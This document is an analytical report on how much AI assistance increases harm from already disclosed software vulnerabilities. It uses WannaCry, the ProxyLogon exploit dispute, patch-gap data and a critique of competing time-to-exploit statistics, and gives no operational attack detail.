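# How Much AI Adds to the Risk from Already Public Software Vulnerabilities

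## What is a known vulnerability, and why do attackers still use it?

A software vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone do what the software's owner did not intend to allow, such as reading private records or running a program on a stranger's computer. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), the rulebook of the international catalogue of disclosed flaws, defines a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to damage confidentiality, integrity or availability. A vulnerability becomes known when somebody publishes it, usually together with a repair. Attackers can keep using it on any machine whose owner has not installed the repair.

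*Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, 2026) attributes a large fraction of real-world harm to flaws of this kind. It gives no figure, but the WannaCry attack shows how large the harm can be. On 12 May 2017, the WannaCry program began locking computers and demanding payment in Bitcoin to release them. It hit more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, according to the *Investigation* (2017) by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog. In England it disrupted at least 80 of the 236 trusts that run hospitals and other services for the National Health Service (NHS). It infected 34 of them, and the other 46 lost services without being infected, some because they shut down their own systems as a precaution. NHS England counted 6,912 cancelled appointments and estimated the total at about 19,494. Five hospitals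 had to send emergency patients elsewhere, though no NHS body reported harm to a patient.

WannaCry spread through a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had fixed on 14 March, 59 days earlier.

### From discovery to installation

CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, a guide from a US centre that helps finders and makers deal with flaws, describes the usual process. Someone discovers a flaw and reports it to the software's maker, or to a coordinator if necessary. The maker checks that the report is accurate, decides how urgent it is, then develops and tests a remedy, ideally a patch (a change to the software that removes the flaw). The maker then announces the flaw and the remedy publicly. The maker controls most of this process but has little control over the last step, when the people who run the software install the patch.

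Much of the work before the announcement happens in private. Disclosure policies commonly include an embargo, a period in which the finder keeps quiet while the maker prepares a fix, although the CVE Program does not require one. Some finders set a deadline. Project Zero, a Google team that hunts for flaws in widely used software, gives makers 90 days and, if they finish in time, allows another 30 days for users to install the fix (Willis, 2025). This private stage leaves few public traces. In *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, a study from Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026) collected dated public records for 3,758 vulnerabilities that attackers appear to have used. They could date the disclosure of 98% of them, but they found no dates for when somebody told the maker.

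When a flaw is made public, the maker normally issues an advisory, a notice that names the affected products and the update to install. The flaw also receives an entry in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), the public catalogue in which each disclosed vulnerability has its own number. The Windows flaw behind WannaCry, for example, is CVE-2017-0145. Organisations around the world assign the numbers, many of them software makers cataloguing flaws in their own products. They can reserve a number during the embargo and fill in the details later. The entries are deliberately short. According to the CVE Program's *Frequently Asked Questions*, an older guide to the catalogue, an entry consists of the number, a brief description and references to reports and advisories, which contain the details. By 3 November 2026 the copy of the catalogue that Bonhomme and Dulaunoy used held 418,263 records.

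### Zero-days and N-days

Attackers can exploit a flaw at any point after someone discovers it, and the name for the flaw depends on whether a fix exists. A zero-day is a vulnerability that someone uses or knows about before the maker has a fix. An N-day is a vulnerability that the maker has disclosed and fixed but that remains on systems without the update. The N stands for the number of days since disclosure.

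Xiao and colleagues reserve "zero-day" for flaws unknown to the software's maintainers, while *SoK* (2025), a survey of automatic vulnerability repair, counts a flaw as a zero-day until its patch is released. Only the second definition includes flaws that are public but unpatched. Flaws are occasionally made public before a patch exists, when the matter is urgent or the maker will not cooperate. The patch is the better dividing line because until it is released, even a careful user has nothing to install.

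The WannaCry flaw went from zero-day to N-day in an unusual way. According to *The need for urgent collective action to keep people safe online*, Microsoft's statement after the attack, the code for exploiting the flaw was stolen from the US National Security Agency. Microsoft complained that governments hoard such flaws when they ought to report them. This one had been discovered but not reported to Microsoft, so it was a zero-day in the agency's hands until 14 March 2017, when it became an N-day for everyone. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers put the stolen code on the internet on 14 April, according to *Security Advisory 2017-012* (2017) from CERT-EU, the security team for the European Union's institutions, and WannaCry followed 28 days later.

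### Why a fix informs both sides

Users need to know that a fix exists, what it applies to and how urgent it is, or they will not install it. But a fix changes the software where the flaw was, so anyone with enough skill and patience can use it to find the flaw. This is why Xiao and colleagues describe the patch as "a roadmap to the bug". The advisory and the CVE entry provide further hints. The CVE Program accepts that any public discussion of a vulnerability may help a hacker, but holds that the benefits of the catalogue outweigh the risk.

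If a software maker shipped a fix without announcing it, attackers could still study the change, and customers would have less reason to install it quickly. But someone who finds a flaw can choose the order in which to release the facts. In the trial that Willis announced in July 2025, Project Zero names the maker, the product and the deadline within about a week of reporting a flaw, and withholds all technical detail until the deadline. Companies that build on the affected software can then prepare, while attackers learn little more than that the product has a flaw.

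Attackers respond to disclosure. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy describe an earlier study in which Bilge and Dumitraş searched security records from 11 million computers and identified 18 vulnerabilities that attackers had used before anyone disclosed them. These secret attacks lasted 312 days on average. After disclosure, the volume of attacks grew by a factor of as much as 100,000. That is the extreme case, and it involves flaws that some attackers already knew how to use, so it doesn't represent the typical entry in the catalogue. But it shows that disclosure can let many attackers use a flaw that only a few knew about while it was secret.

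### The patch gap

How useful an N-day is to attackers depends mainly on the patch gap, the time between a fix becoming public and its installation on the systems that need it. The start of the gap is often hard to date from public records. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy found dated evidence of a fix for only 590 of their 3,758 vulnerabilities, or 15.7%. The end differs from one machine to the next and organisations seldom publish it, so the two researchers leave it out of their calculations.

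NHS Digital, the health service's technology body, sent alerts on 17 March and 28 April 2017 asking NHS trusts to install Microsoft's fix, but the Department of Health had no formal way of checking whether they had done so. Before the WannaCry attack, NHS Digital had assessed security at 88 of the 236 trusts. None had passed, but NHS Digital could not force any of them to act.

Old equipment explains only part of the damage. Most of the infected machines ran Windows 7, for which a fix had been available since March. About 5% of the NHS's computers and devices still ran Windows XP, which Microsoft no longer supported and for which it had issued no general fix. The National Audit Office found no clear link between infection and the quality of a trust's leadership, as rated by inspectors. Infected trusts tended to be larger, and some described difficulty joining up computer systems after a merger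 and keeping many versions of Windows running side by side. By the Sunday evening, two days into a national emergency, only 44% of general practices had the necessary patches.

Some users cannot fix a flaw themselves. Certain hospital scanners had Windows XP built in, and only their suppliers could update them. Willis describes a similar delay, the "upstream patch gap", in phones and other devices, where a chip maker may finish a fix long before the companies that sell the devices pass it on. Whichever company is slow, the device stays vulnerable until the update reaches it and the user installs it.

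Other defenses can also make an unpatched machine hard to attack. Trusts that had properly managed their firewalls, which filter traffic between a network and the internet, would have been safe from WannaCry even without the update. Trusts could have cut the old scanners off from the rest of the network, though this would have taken some manual work.

### From a demonstration to an attack

A proof of concept demonstrates that a vulnerability can be triggered, and may only make a program crash. Reproducing a disclosed vulnerability means showing in a test environment that it is real and can be triggered, which usually produces a proof of concept. Defenders routinely do this, since a software maker has to confirm that a report is accurate and a company may want to know whether a published flaw affects its own systems. An exploit is a working means of using the vulnerability to gain access or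 control.

Xiao and colleagues regard the proof of concept as one of the hardest steps towards an exploit, because it shows that its author has found the flaw and can trigger it at will, but they also say it is "not yet an exploit". People who count attacks have to distinguish the two. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy never treat a proof of concept as evidence of exploitation. When they traced their own figures back to the source, they found that one automated collector had been recording the publication of exploits as if it were their use. This mistake accounted for 40% of the exploitation dates in their first measurement.

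An attacker who has an exploit still has to find machines that contain the flaw, deliver the exploit to them and go unnoticed for long enough to achieve their aim. WannaCry handled the first two steps by spreading from one Windows machine to the next without human help, so organisations with large Windows networks were among the worst affected. But it was noticed quickly, with the first NHS trusts reporting trouble on the Friday morning. That evening a security researcher activated a kill switch, a mechanism in the program that stopped it from locking any more devices. As a result, some organisations that WannaCry had already infected never lost their files.

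The 59 days between fix and attack therefore need careful reading. Xiao and colleagues cite them as an example from the time when working back from a patch was slow, specialist work that gave defenders weeks to respond. WannaCry is a weak example of that. Its makers had no need to study Microsoft's fix, since they used exploit code that was already public, as Microsoft explained at the time. The code was older than the patch. Whatever occupied the makers in the 28 days after the leak, it was not the discovery of how to use the flaw. (Attackers now often move far faster than they did, whatever the cause.)

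WannaCry's makers could download that exploit, so they would have gained nothing from AI help in writing it, even if today's systems had existed in 2017. Most flaws have no public exploit. In another study that Bonhomme and Dulaunoy summarise, Householder and colleagues examined 75,807 CVE entries and found public exploit code for 3,164, about 4%. For the rest, an attacker must write an exploit, pay someone who can, or choose another flaw. An even smaller share of flaws have recorded attacks. Of the 3,758 vulnerabilities with evidence of exploitation, 3,690 have CVE numbers, and these make up less than 1% of the CVE catalogue, although some attacks surely go unrecorded.

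There are two possible explanations for why attackers leave many known vulnerabilities unused. One is that few people have the skill to build exploits, in which case AI that supplies the skill could bring thousands of neglected flaws into use. The other is that attackers already have as many exploits as they can use, and the neglected flaws are in products that few people run or that offer little worth stealing. In that case, a new source of exploits would change much less. The open question is how much AI adds when the flaw and its fix, and sometimes the exploit, are already public.

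## How is the extra harm from AI help counted?

Counterfactual uplift is the expected harm from attacks when AI help is available, minus the expected harm from the attacks that would have happened without it. Expected harm is harm weighted by its probability, so a one-in-ten chance of losing $1 million counts as $100,000. The subtraction matters because criminals attacked known flaws long before AI could help them. The uplift is zero for an attacker who could have downloaded an equally good exploit, as WannaCry's makers did, no matter how much damage the attack does.

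In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) turn this definition into a formula. For each route of attack, they multiply the number of attempts in a year by the probability that an attempt succeeds and by the harm from each success. They calculate this with and without AI help, subtract, and add up the differences across all routes. The result depends heavily on the starting figure for the yearly cost of cybercrime worldwide, which they put at about $500 billion, with a plausible range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. By comparison, people reported $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI in 2024. Across the plausible range, a 10% increase could mean anywhere from $10 billion to $100 billion a year, and known flaws account for only part of that.

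AI help can add to the harm from known flaws in four ways. Exploits may appear earlier, when fewer owners have installed the fix, so each attempt is more likely to succeed. The other three ways mainly increase the number of attempts. Attackers may exploit more flaws, more people may become able to attack, and each attacker may reach more targets in the same time. These effects can multiply, so if twice as many attackers each try twice as many machines, they make four times as many attempts. The effects can also overlap, because when two gangs break into the same server, the second usually adds less damage.

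Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) tried to quantify such a model for nine kinds of cyberattack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They used threat reports, past cases and expert review to build a baseline with little or no AI use. For one scenario, nine security experts then estimated how the baseline would change if attackers had AI systems with given scores on two hacking tests. For the other eight, the team used language models to imitate experts. The AI systems of the time raised the estimated harm in seven of the nine scenarios. The number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage per attack all contributed, and none dominated in every scenario. But the human experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and the team advises against basing decisions on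 the exact figures. So the channels that add people and targets are probably the hardest to estimate.

### Marginal risk

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out how to fairly assess claims that releasing open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, would help criminals. It uses the term marginal risk for the risk that a model adds beyond older technology, closed models or some other point of reference. One such reference is web search. For example, a language model may give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, but the same information may be available through a search.

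Kapoor and colleagues' framework has six steps. The analyst first names the threat, including who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources. The next two steps are to describe the risk that already exists without the model and the existing defences against it. The analyst then gives evidence of what the model adds to the risk, judges how easily defenders could adapt to the added risk, and states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. They stress that an incomplete study may be sound within its scope, but cannot by itself show that open-weight models increase the danger.

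Kapoor and colleagues also assessed the use of AI to detect vulnerabilities automatically. They noted that attackers already had automated tools for this, and they knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded with open-weight models. Defenders could use the same technology and had better access to their own systems. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was low, assuming that defenders would keep their better access to the best tools and that the balance would not shift dramatically as models improved.

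The 2024 verdict is out of date because the models have improved a great deal since. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) describes Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic released to selected organisations in April 2026, as able to find and exploit flaws with little human help. The steps that led to the 2024 verdict are still the right ones, but few people follow them. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most current evaluations still do not compare models systematically with the tools and models that people already have.

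Kapoor and colleagues say that their framework offers no way to weigh a model's added benefits against its added risks, and that it covers only risks somebody has thought of. It also leaves the choice of baseline to the analyst. That choice can decide the answer, since a model may add a lot of risk compared with no AI but little compared with other AI models.

### What attackers have without AI

For a known flaw, the baseline starts with exploit code that anyone can download. *Historical Analysis of Exploit Availability Timelines* (Householder, Chrabaszcz and colleagues, 2020) found such code for about 4% of CVE entries, with a median delay of two days. The mean delay was 91 days because a minority of exploits surfaced much later.

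Other counts vary with the period and the method. The Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Volume 7* (2021) puts the share at 6.5% for flaws published from 2017 to 2020, against 22.4% in an older set going back to 1999. The share fell mainly because the catalogue grew much faster than the supply of exploits after the CVE Program let many more organisations assign numbers. Cyentia, a data research firm, used records from Kenna Security, which sells vulnerability management software and commissioned the study. Cyentia's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild* (2024) covers the whole catalogue up to May 2024 but counts only attacks.

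| Source | Vulnerabilities | With public exploit code | With recorded attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyentia Institute, older set | 94,077, published 1999–2017 | 22.4% | 1.8% |
| Cyentia Institute, newer set | 59,695, published 2017–2020 | 6.5% | 3.7% |
| Householder and colleagues | 75,807 | 4.1% within a year | not measured |
| Cyentia Institute, 2024 study | 237,687, all to May 2024 | not given | about 6% |
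| Mosk, makers outside the study's three comparison groups | 84,790, published January 2024 to March 2026 | 4.75% | 1.49% |

The attack figures are not directly comparable. The 2024 study counts any flaw that the contributing security organisations ever saw someone try to use, while Mosk relies on catalogues of confirmed exploitation and follows recent flaws for seven months to almost three years.

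Public exploit code is a poor guide to which flaws attackers use. In Cyentia's newer set, only 1.3% of flaws had both public code and recorded attacks. Four in five flaws with public code had no known attack, and about two-thirds of the attacked flaws had no known public code. Some flaws are easy enough to exploit without code, and in other cases attackers presumably had private code. Attackers can therefore sometimes use a flaw that has no public exploit, and an analyst who assumes they can't will overstate what AI adds.

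Free tools package much of the public code. *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (Akhoundali, Rietveld and Gadyatskaya, 2026) counted 46,991 exploits in Exploit-DB, a public archive, in February 2026. Metasploit, a free framework that security testers use to try out attacks, had only 2,628, but they were more uniform and better designed. Nuclei, a scanner that checks websites and other services for known weaknesses, had 12,644 templates. These totals include duplicates and flaws without CVE numbers, so adding them together would be misleading. New code increasingly appears on GitHub, the code-sharing site. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023), a paper on a system that predicts which flaws attackers will use, counted 1,591 exploits published there in 2022, compared with 196 in Exploit-DB and 94 in Metasploit.

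Testers can also buy exploits. *Expected Exploitability* (2021), a report on predicting which flaws will get working exploits, cites one such product, the D2 Exploitation Pack. Akhoundali and colleagues excluded private sources from their counts because researchers have trouble accessing them, so the counts understate what a paying customer can get.

Allodi (2017), in *Economic Factors of Vulnerability Trade and Exploitation*, studied a Russian cybercrime market where sellers offer exploits in packages. Attackers had used 93% of the critical vulnerabilities on sale and 62% of the others, far above the rate for the catalogue as a whole. Exploits that the market's members discussed more were also more likely to be used in attacks. The sellers presumably picked flaws that their customers wanted, so these percentages don't show what would happen if someone sold exploits for an ordinary flaw.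 The study does show that attackers without technical skill could already buy some exploits.

### Does public exploit code lead to more attacks?

Like AI help, public exploit code gives attackers something that would otherwise take skill to make. If publishing such code raises the number of attacks, AI that writes it on request may do the same. The Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 1* found that detections of attacks on a flaw increase five-fold once exploit code is published, and that flaws with public code are seven times more likely to be attacked than flaws without it.

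In a fuller test in Volume 7, the Cyentia Institute combined patching records for 13 million devices at nearly 500 organisations with attack data from the security company Fortinet and others. It compared flaws whose exploit code, including proofs of concept, came out before the patch with flaws whose patch came first. Where the code came first, attacks ran on average 98 days earlier. The gap was 47 days in the previous volume, and the firm warns that it widens with longer observation.

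The data contain no evidence that publishing code early made defenders patch or notice attacks sooner. Owners took an average of 63 days to fix flaws whose code came first, against 53 days for the others. Detection signatures, the patterns that security products use to recognise an attack, also arrived later. That left the firm with the explanation that early code helps attackers. Among flaws that attackers used, those with public code drew nearly 15 times as much attack activity as the rest, at six times as many organisations. For flaws that let an attacker run programs remotely, the ratio was nearly 30.

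The firm says it ruled out every other explanation for the 98 days, but it tested only those two. Researchers may write demonstration code for the same flaws that attackers find attractive, in which case the flaws' appeal would explain both the code and the attacks. The Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Volume 6* (2020) found only a very weak link between how widely organisations use a product and how much attackers target it, which gives little support to the idea that both groups simply choose popular products. But a flaw can also be attractive for other reasons, such as how easy it is to use or what it gives access to, and comparing different flaws cannot fully separate these from the effect of the code.

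A second difficulty is that attackers have limited time, so new code for one flaw may draw them away from another. Attacks on the first flaw would then rise sharply while the total number of attacks hardly changed. Counterfactual uplift includes only the change in the total.

In April 2026 Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave a small group of large US firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could find flaws in their own and open-source software. Mosk compared these firms with others that had no access. The Glasswing firms disclosed many more flaws than before, and the number with public exploit code rose by about two-thirds relative to a group of large non-Chinese firms. The total number that attackers exploited within three months of disclosure did not change detectably, staying at about 6.5 a month. Mosk interprets this as what one would expect if attackers have limited capacity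 and choose the flaws with the best return.

These numbers are small, and Mosk notes that they rule out a doubling of exploited flaws but not a moderate rise or fall. They also count flaws rather than victims, so they would miss attackers using the same few flaws more heavily. The attackers did not have Mythos Preview themselves. Still, many more exploits became public with no visible rise in the number of flaws under attack. This direct observation weakens any argument that treats each new exploit as a new wave of attacks.

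Attacks are also very unevenly spread. In the 2024 study, half of the exploited flaws were never used against more than 0.02% of the organisations observed, and only 4.5% were used against more than a tenth. Of 8.6 million daily observations of attack activity, 38% involved flaws more than ten years old and 6% involved flaws less than a year old. These are counts of attempts, many probably automated and futile, so they are a poor measure of damage. But much of this activity uses old flaws for which attackers have had years to obtain exploits.

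### The dispute over the Exchange exploit

In March 2021 security researchers argued over whether publishing a demonstration of an attack adds harm once attacks are under way. Microsoft had just issued emergency patches for four flaws, together known as ProxyLogon, in its email server software, Exchange. Packet Storm's *Critics Fume After Github Removes Exploit Code For Exchange Vulnerabilities* reported that Hafnium, a Chinese state-sponsored group, had been using the flaws since January, that at least ten such groups had now used them, and that an estimated 125,000 servers still lacked the patch. On 10 March the researcher Nguyen Jang posted a proof of concept on GitHub, which Microsoft owns, and GitHub took it down.

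GitHub said it removed the code because it concerned a recently disclosed flaw under active attack, according to Malwarebytes' *ProxyLogon PoC becomes a game of whack-a-mole* (2021). Critics answered that a patch existed, and some accused GitHub of a double standard because it had left up code for patched flaws in other companies' products. Malwarebytes, a security company, had some sympathy with Microsoft because a patch doesn't protect a system until it is installed. Tenable's *GitHub’s Role in, and Responsibility to, the Security Community* argued that the removal kept defenders from studying the code but did not stop attackers.

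The harm that the removal prevented depends on how many attackers wanted the code, had none of their own and would not look elsewhere. The ten groups already had what they needed. Vumetric's *Microsoft's GitHub under fire after disappearing proof-of-concept exploit* (2021) reported that the code was still available on GitLab, a rival site, and the security firm Praetorian published its own method for working out an attack. That leaves less skilled attackers who would have used the code on GitHub but not searched for it elsewhere. Nobody knows how many there were. The harm to defenders is just as hard to measure, though it was also reduced because they could use the same alternatives.

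GitHub changed its policy after asking for comments. Akhoundali and colleagues report that it now allows security material that can be used for both attack and defence, though it may remove code when someone uses the site to deliver exploits or malware. The reasoning is that attackers already trade exploits privately, so restricting public copies mainly hinders defenders.

### An illustrative calculation

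The following example uses a hypothetical vulnerability. It counts only the extra harm from exploits appearing earlier and shows how much the result depends on the baseline.

Suppose that 10,000 machines are unpatched on day 0, when the fix comes out, and that owners patch half of the remainder every 43 days. (Real patching times vary widely between products.) On day *t* the number still unpatched is 10,000 × 2^(−*t*/43). If an exploit appears on day *T*, one can measure the exposure in machine-days, counting one for each machine that spends one day unpatched after that date. Adding these up from day *T* onwards gives

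10,000 × (43 / ln 2) × 2^(−*T*/43),

where ln 2 is about 0.693. With an exploit on day 0 the total is about 620,000 machine-days, and each day of delay reduces it by 1.6%.

| Exploit without AI | Exploit with AI | Machine-days without AI | Machine-days with AI | Added by AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 30 | Day 1 | 382,000 | 610,000 | 228,000 (60%) |
| Day 5 | Day 0.5 | 572,000 | 615,000 | 43,000 (7.5%) |
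| Never | Day 1 | 0 | 610,000 | 610,000 |

In the first two rows, AI produces an exploit within about a day. The percentage increase in exposure is eight times as large when the attacker would otherwise have needed a month as when the attacker would have needed five days. The increase depends on the number of days saved, so the speed-up factor is misleading. Going from five days to half a day is a tenfold speed-up, but even an instant exploit would increase exposure by only 8.4% over the five-day baseline.

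The percentages are the same whether the attacker hits every unpatched machine on day *T* or attacks build up gradually, as long as the whole pattern moves earlier together with the exploit. But they do depend on steady patching. If some owners never patch, their machines are exposed no matter when the exploit arrives, so the percentage falls. It would also fall if an earlier attack led owners to patch sooner, although the Cyentia Institute saw no such speed-up where exploit code came out early.

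The first two rows also leave out any increase in the number of attackers or in the machines each can reach. A machine-day of exposure does no harm by itself, so if AI doubled the number of competent attackers, the harm could rise even if the date of the first exploit stayed the same. The rows also ignore attackers' limited capacity, which might mean that time spent on this flaw is taken from another.

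Their largest omission is flaws that nobody would have exploited without AI, which is why the table has a third row. The baseline there is zero, so no percentage can be calculated, and all 610,000 machine-days are uplift. That is about fourteen times the exposure added by moving an exploit from day 5 to day 0.5. If AI help sped up fourteen exploits by that much and also brought one neglected flaw into use, that flaw would account for about half of the added exposure. It is unclear how many neglected flaws are worth an attacker's time, and one on 500 machines instead of 10,000 would add only a twentieth as much.

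## How quickly are disclosed flaws exploited, and is AI the cause?

The calculation above took the day of the first exploit as given, but that day is hard to observe. Security firms publish estimates of time to exploit, the interval between a patch or disclosure and the first observed attack. The best-known series have all fallen steeply, and headlines often credit AI, but the firms measure between different events and count different flaws. For 2020, time to exploit is 44 days in one series and 745 in another.

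### Why Mandiant's average turned negative

Mandiant, a Google-owned company that investigates break-ins, calculates the average time from a patch to the first known attack for flaws it knows have been exploited. The average was 63 days for 2018 and 2019 and 44 days for 2020 and early 2021, according to SoS-VO's *Time-To-Exploit*. It fell to 32 days for 2021 and 2022 and to five days for 2023, according to SC Media's *Threat actors exploit zero days within 5 days, says Google’s Mandiant*. It was −1 day for 2024 and an estimated −7 days for 2025, meaning that the first known attack came before the patch on average, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* (2026).

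A flaw has a negative time to exploit when attackers used it before the patch came out, which makes it a zero-day. An N-day can never contribute a negative number. So the average went below zero because of the zero-days in the sample, and it can keep falling even if attackers take as long as ever to turn a published fix into an attack. Suppose that a share *z* of the flaws are zero-days, in use for an average of *a* days before the patch, and that attackers start using the rest an average of *b* days after it. The mean is then

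(1 − *z*) × *b* − *z* × *a*.

If zero-days are exploited an average of 20 days before disclosure and N-days an average of 40 days after it, the mean time to exploit is 4 days in a sample with 60% zero-days. With 80% zero-days, the mean falls to −8 days, even though attackers exploit N-days no faster.

The mean also depends on things that have little to do with attackers' speed. When a software maker takes longer to produce a patch, *a* grows and the mean falls. The mean also falls when a flaw turns out to have been used secretly by spies for a long time. Bilge and Dumitraş found that zero-days were used in secret for 312 days on average, and one such flaw in a sample of 138 would lower the mean by more than two days.

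Of the 138 flaws in Mandiant's 2023 sample, attackers first exploited 97 as zero-days and 41 as N-days, according to Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines*. Mandiant said that the time to exploit fell to five days partly because zero-days made up a growing share, and that attackers were also getting faster with N-days. For 2025, Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, takes the time to exploit of −7 days to mean that attacks now routinely begin before a patch exists. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) lists the fall as a sign that zero-day exploitation is accelerating.

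Figures for N-days alone are more useful here but rarer. StackHawk (2026), a security vendor, quotes Google's finding that attackers exploited 12% of already disclosed flaws within a day of the patch, 29% within a week and 56% within a month. Those shares match 5, 12 and 23 of the 41 N-days in the 2023 sample, so they probably describe that year. If so, 44% of those N-days went more than a month without a recorded attack, although the headline average that year was five days.

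Time to exploit is also based only on the first attack on each flaw. At least two groups used a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint software as a zero-day in 2025, and three more began using it after the patches came out in late July. Mandiant's average counts this flaw only as a zero-day, so it leaves out the later attacks, which are the ones that prompt patching could have stopped.

### Counting from the CVE entry

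VulnCheck, a company that sells data on exploits, measures time to exploitation from the day a flaw's CVE entry is published. Its yearly count includes every flaw for which the first evidence of attack appeared that year, however old the flaw. In *State of Exploitation 2026*, Garrity (2026) counted 884 such flaws for 2025. Attackers had used 28.96% of them on or before the day of CVE publication, up from 23.6% in 2024. In the first half of 2026 that share fell to 23.43%, while the median time from publication to the first evidence of attack fell from 120 days to 80 (VulnCheck, *State of Exploitation 1H 2026*, 2026).

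| First evidence of attack | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| On or before the day of CVE publication | 256 (29.0%) | 116 (23.4%) |
| 1–31 days after | 80 (9.0%) | 75 (15.2%) |
| 32–365 days after | 228 (25.8%) | 156 (31.5%) |
| 1–2 years after | 92 (10.4%) | 56 (11.3%) |
| More than 2 years after | 228 (25.8%) | 92 (18.6%) |
| Total | 884 | 495 |

If AI were helping attackers exploit newly published flaws, the effect would show up in the second row. The count there was almost as high in six months of 2026 as in the whole of 2025, so the monthly rate nearly doubled. But the figure in the first row fell slightly over the same period. VulnCheck puts the number of flaws attacked within 31 days of publication at roughly 200, which it considers level with 2024 (196) and 2025 (194). Some of the shift between the two rows may come from record-keeping. If a CVE entry is published a few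 days earlier than it would have been in the past, an attack that would have come before publication now comes after it.

The drop in the median has a similar weakness. It partly reflects a smaller share of old flaws, since 36% of the 2025 flaws were more than a year old when the first evidence of exploitation appeared, compared with 30% of the 2026 ones. The number of new CVE entries also grew by 45% in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months. Having more new flaws to choose from would lower the median even if attackers worked at the same pace.

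As Garrity points out, an attack on or before publication day does not always mean a zero-day either. The CVE entry may come after the maker's own notice, and Garrity told Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure* (2026) that using the entry's date as the moment of discovery is a simplification. VulnCheck also published the entries for 81 of the 884 flaws itself. When a firm writes an entry because it has already seen attacks, the flaw is automatically counted in the first row.

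Rapid7's *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report* (2026) covers a narrower set of flaws, those with a severity score of 7 or more out of 10. It measures the time from a flaw's publication to its listing in the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, which includes however long the agency takes to learn of an attack and act on it. Between 2024 and 2025 the median fell from 8.5 days to 5.0, and the mean from 61.0 days to 28.5. However, the 2024 flaws may have had a year longer to reach the list. Late additions hardly affect a median but can raise a mean a lot, so I would expect the 2025 mean to rise.

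Rapid7 also counted 146 exploited flaws among the severe ones published in 2025, up from 71 in 2024 and 7 in 2022. The rise since 2022 is probably overstated, because Rapid7's early records seem to be incomplete. Mandiant's analysis for 2021 and 2022 covered 246 exploited flaws, although it included less severe ones.

### Clocks that stop at exploit code

The most dramatic numbers come from the Zero Day Clock, a public dashboard created by Sergej Epp of the security company Sysdig. The newsletter Resilient Cyber gave the dashboard's median time to exploit as 771 days for 2018 and 84 days for 2021. *AI closes vulnerability window as zero-day exploits surge* (Geenens, 2026) reported that its mean fell from 21.5 days for 2025 to −8 hours for 2026, as of 23 July. In the headline of *AI shrinks zero-day exploit time from a year to a single day*, Tom's Hardware credited the drop to AI and forecast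 a time of one minute.

Geenens, who works for the security vendor Radware, describes the figure as the time from public disclosure to the first detected attack. But by its own account, the Zero Day Clock dashboard ends the count at the earliest date from any of its exploit sources, including VulnCheck's database of exploit code. A researcher's published demonstration can therefore set the end date without any attack. The count starts when the US National Vulnerability Database publishes the flaw, and the dashboard labels any flaw with an earlier exploit date a zero-day. That would include flaws whose exploit code appeared after the maker's patch but before the database entry, which may partly explain why the dashboard's zero-day rate passed 80%.

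| Series | Clock starts | Clock stops | Zero-day share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandiant, 2023 | Patch | First known attack | 70% |
| VulnCheck, 2025 | CVE publication | Earliest evidence of attack | At most about 29% |
| Rapid7, 2025 | Publication of the flaw | Addition to CISA's list | Not given |
| Zero Day Clock, July 2026 | National Vulnerability Database entry | Earliest date in any exploit source, including exploit code | Over 80% |

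*N-Day Vulnerability Trends*, from Flashpoint, another threat intelligence company, reports that time to exploit fell from 745 days in 2020 to 44 in 2025. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Time to Exploit Plummets as N-Day Flaws Dominate*, N-days make up more than 80% of the exploited flaws on Flashpoint's list. A different firm's figures could be cited for the opposite claim, that four in five exploited flaws are zero-days, but Flashpoint's list accumulates over the years, so it is not directly comparable with one year's sample.

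The early part of the Zero Day Clock's series is also weak. jericho.blog's *Zero Day Clock* (2026), by a historian of vulnerabilities, objects that the project leaves key terms undefined and that almost nobody kept lists of exploited flaws in 2018. CISA's list began only in November 2021. If it were the only source for a flaw published in July 2018, the time to exploit would appear to be more than 1,200 days, even if attackers had used the flaw the same week.

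Recent years have the opposite bias, because flaws that attackers will take up late are still missing from the data. StackHawk acknowledges this but wrongly argues that an unfinished year can only pull the average towards zero, not make it negative. If attackers exploit five of ten flaws 10 days before disclosure, two 15 days after and three 300 days after, the mean is 88 days after disclosure. Before the last three attacks happen, the mean is about −3 days. The early attacks are real, but the sign of the average depends on when it is calculated.

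The Zero Day Clock's one-minute forecast depends on the choice to fit an exponential decay. Such a curve falls by the same proportion every year and never reaches zero, so if extended far enough, it will predict one hour and then one minute for any series that has dropped sharply.

### Google's count for 2026

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), published on 30 September, has the most detailed data on the current year. It covers January 2025 to August 2026. Markovic (2026) reports its main figures in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*. Disclosures more than doubled, from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. Attackers exploited 141 flaws in those eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025. Google saw attacks on one in 431 of the flaws disclosed this year.

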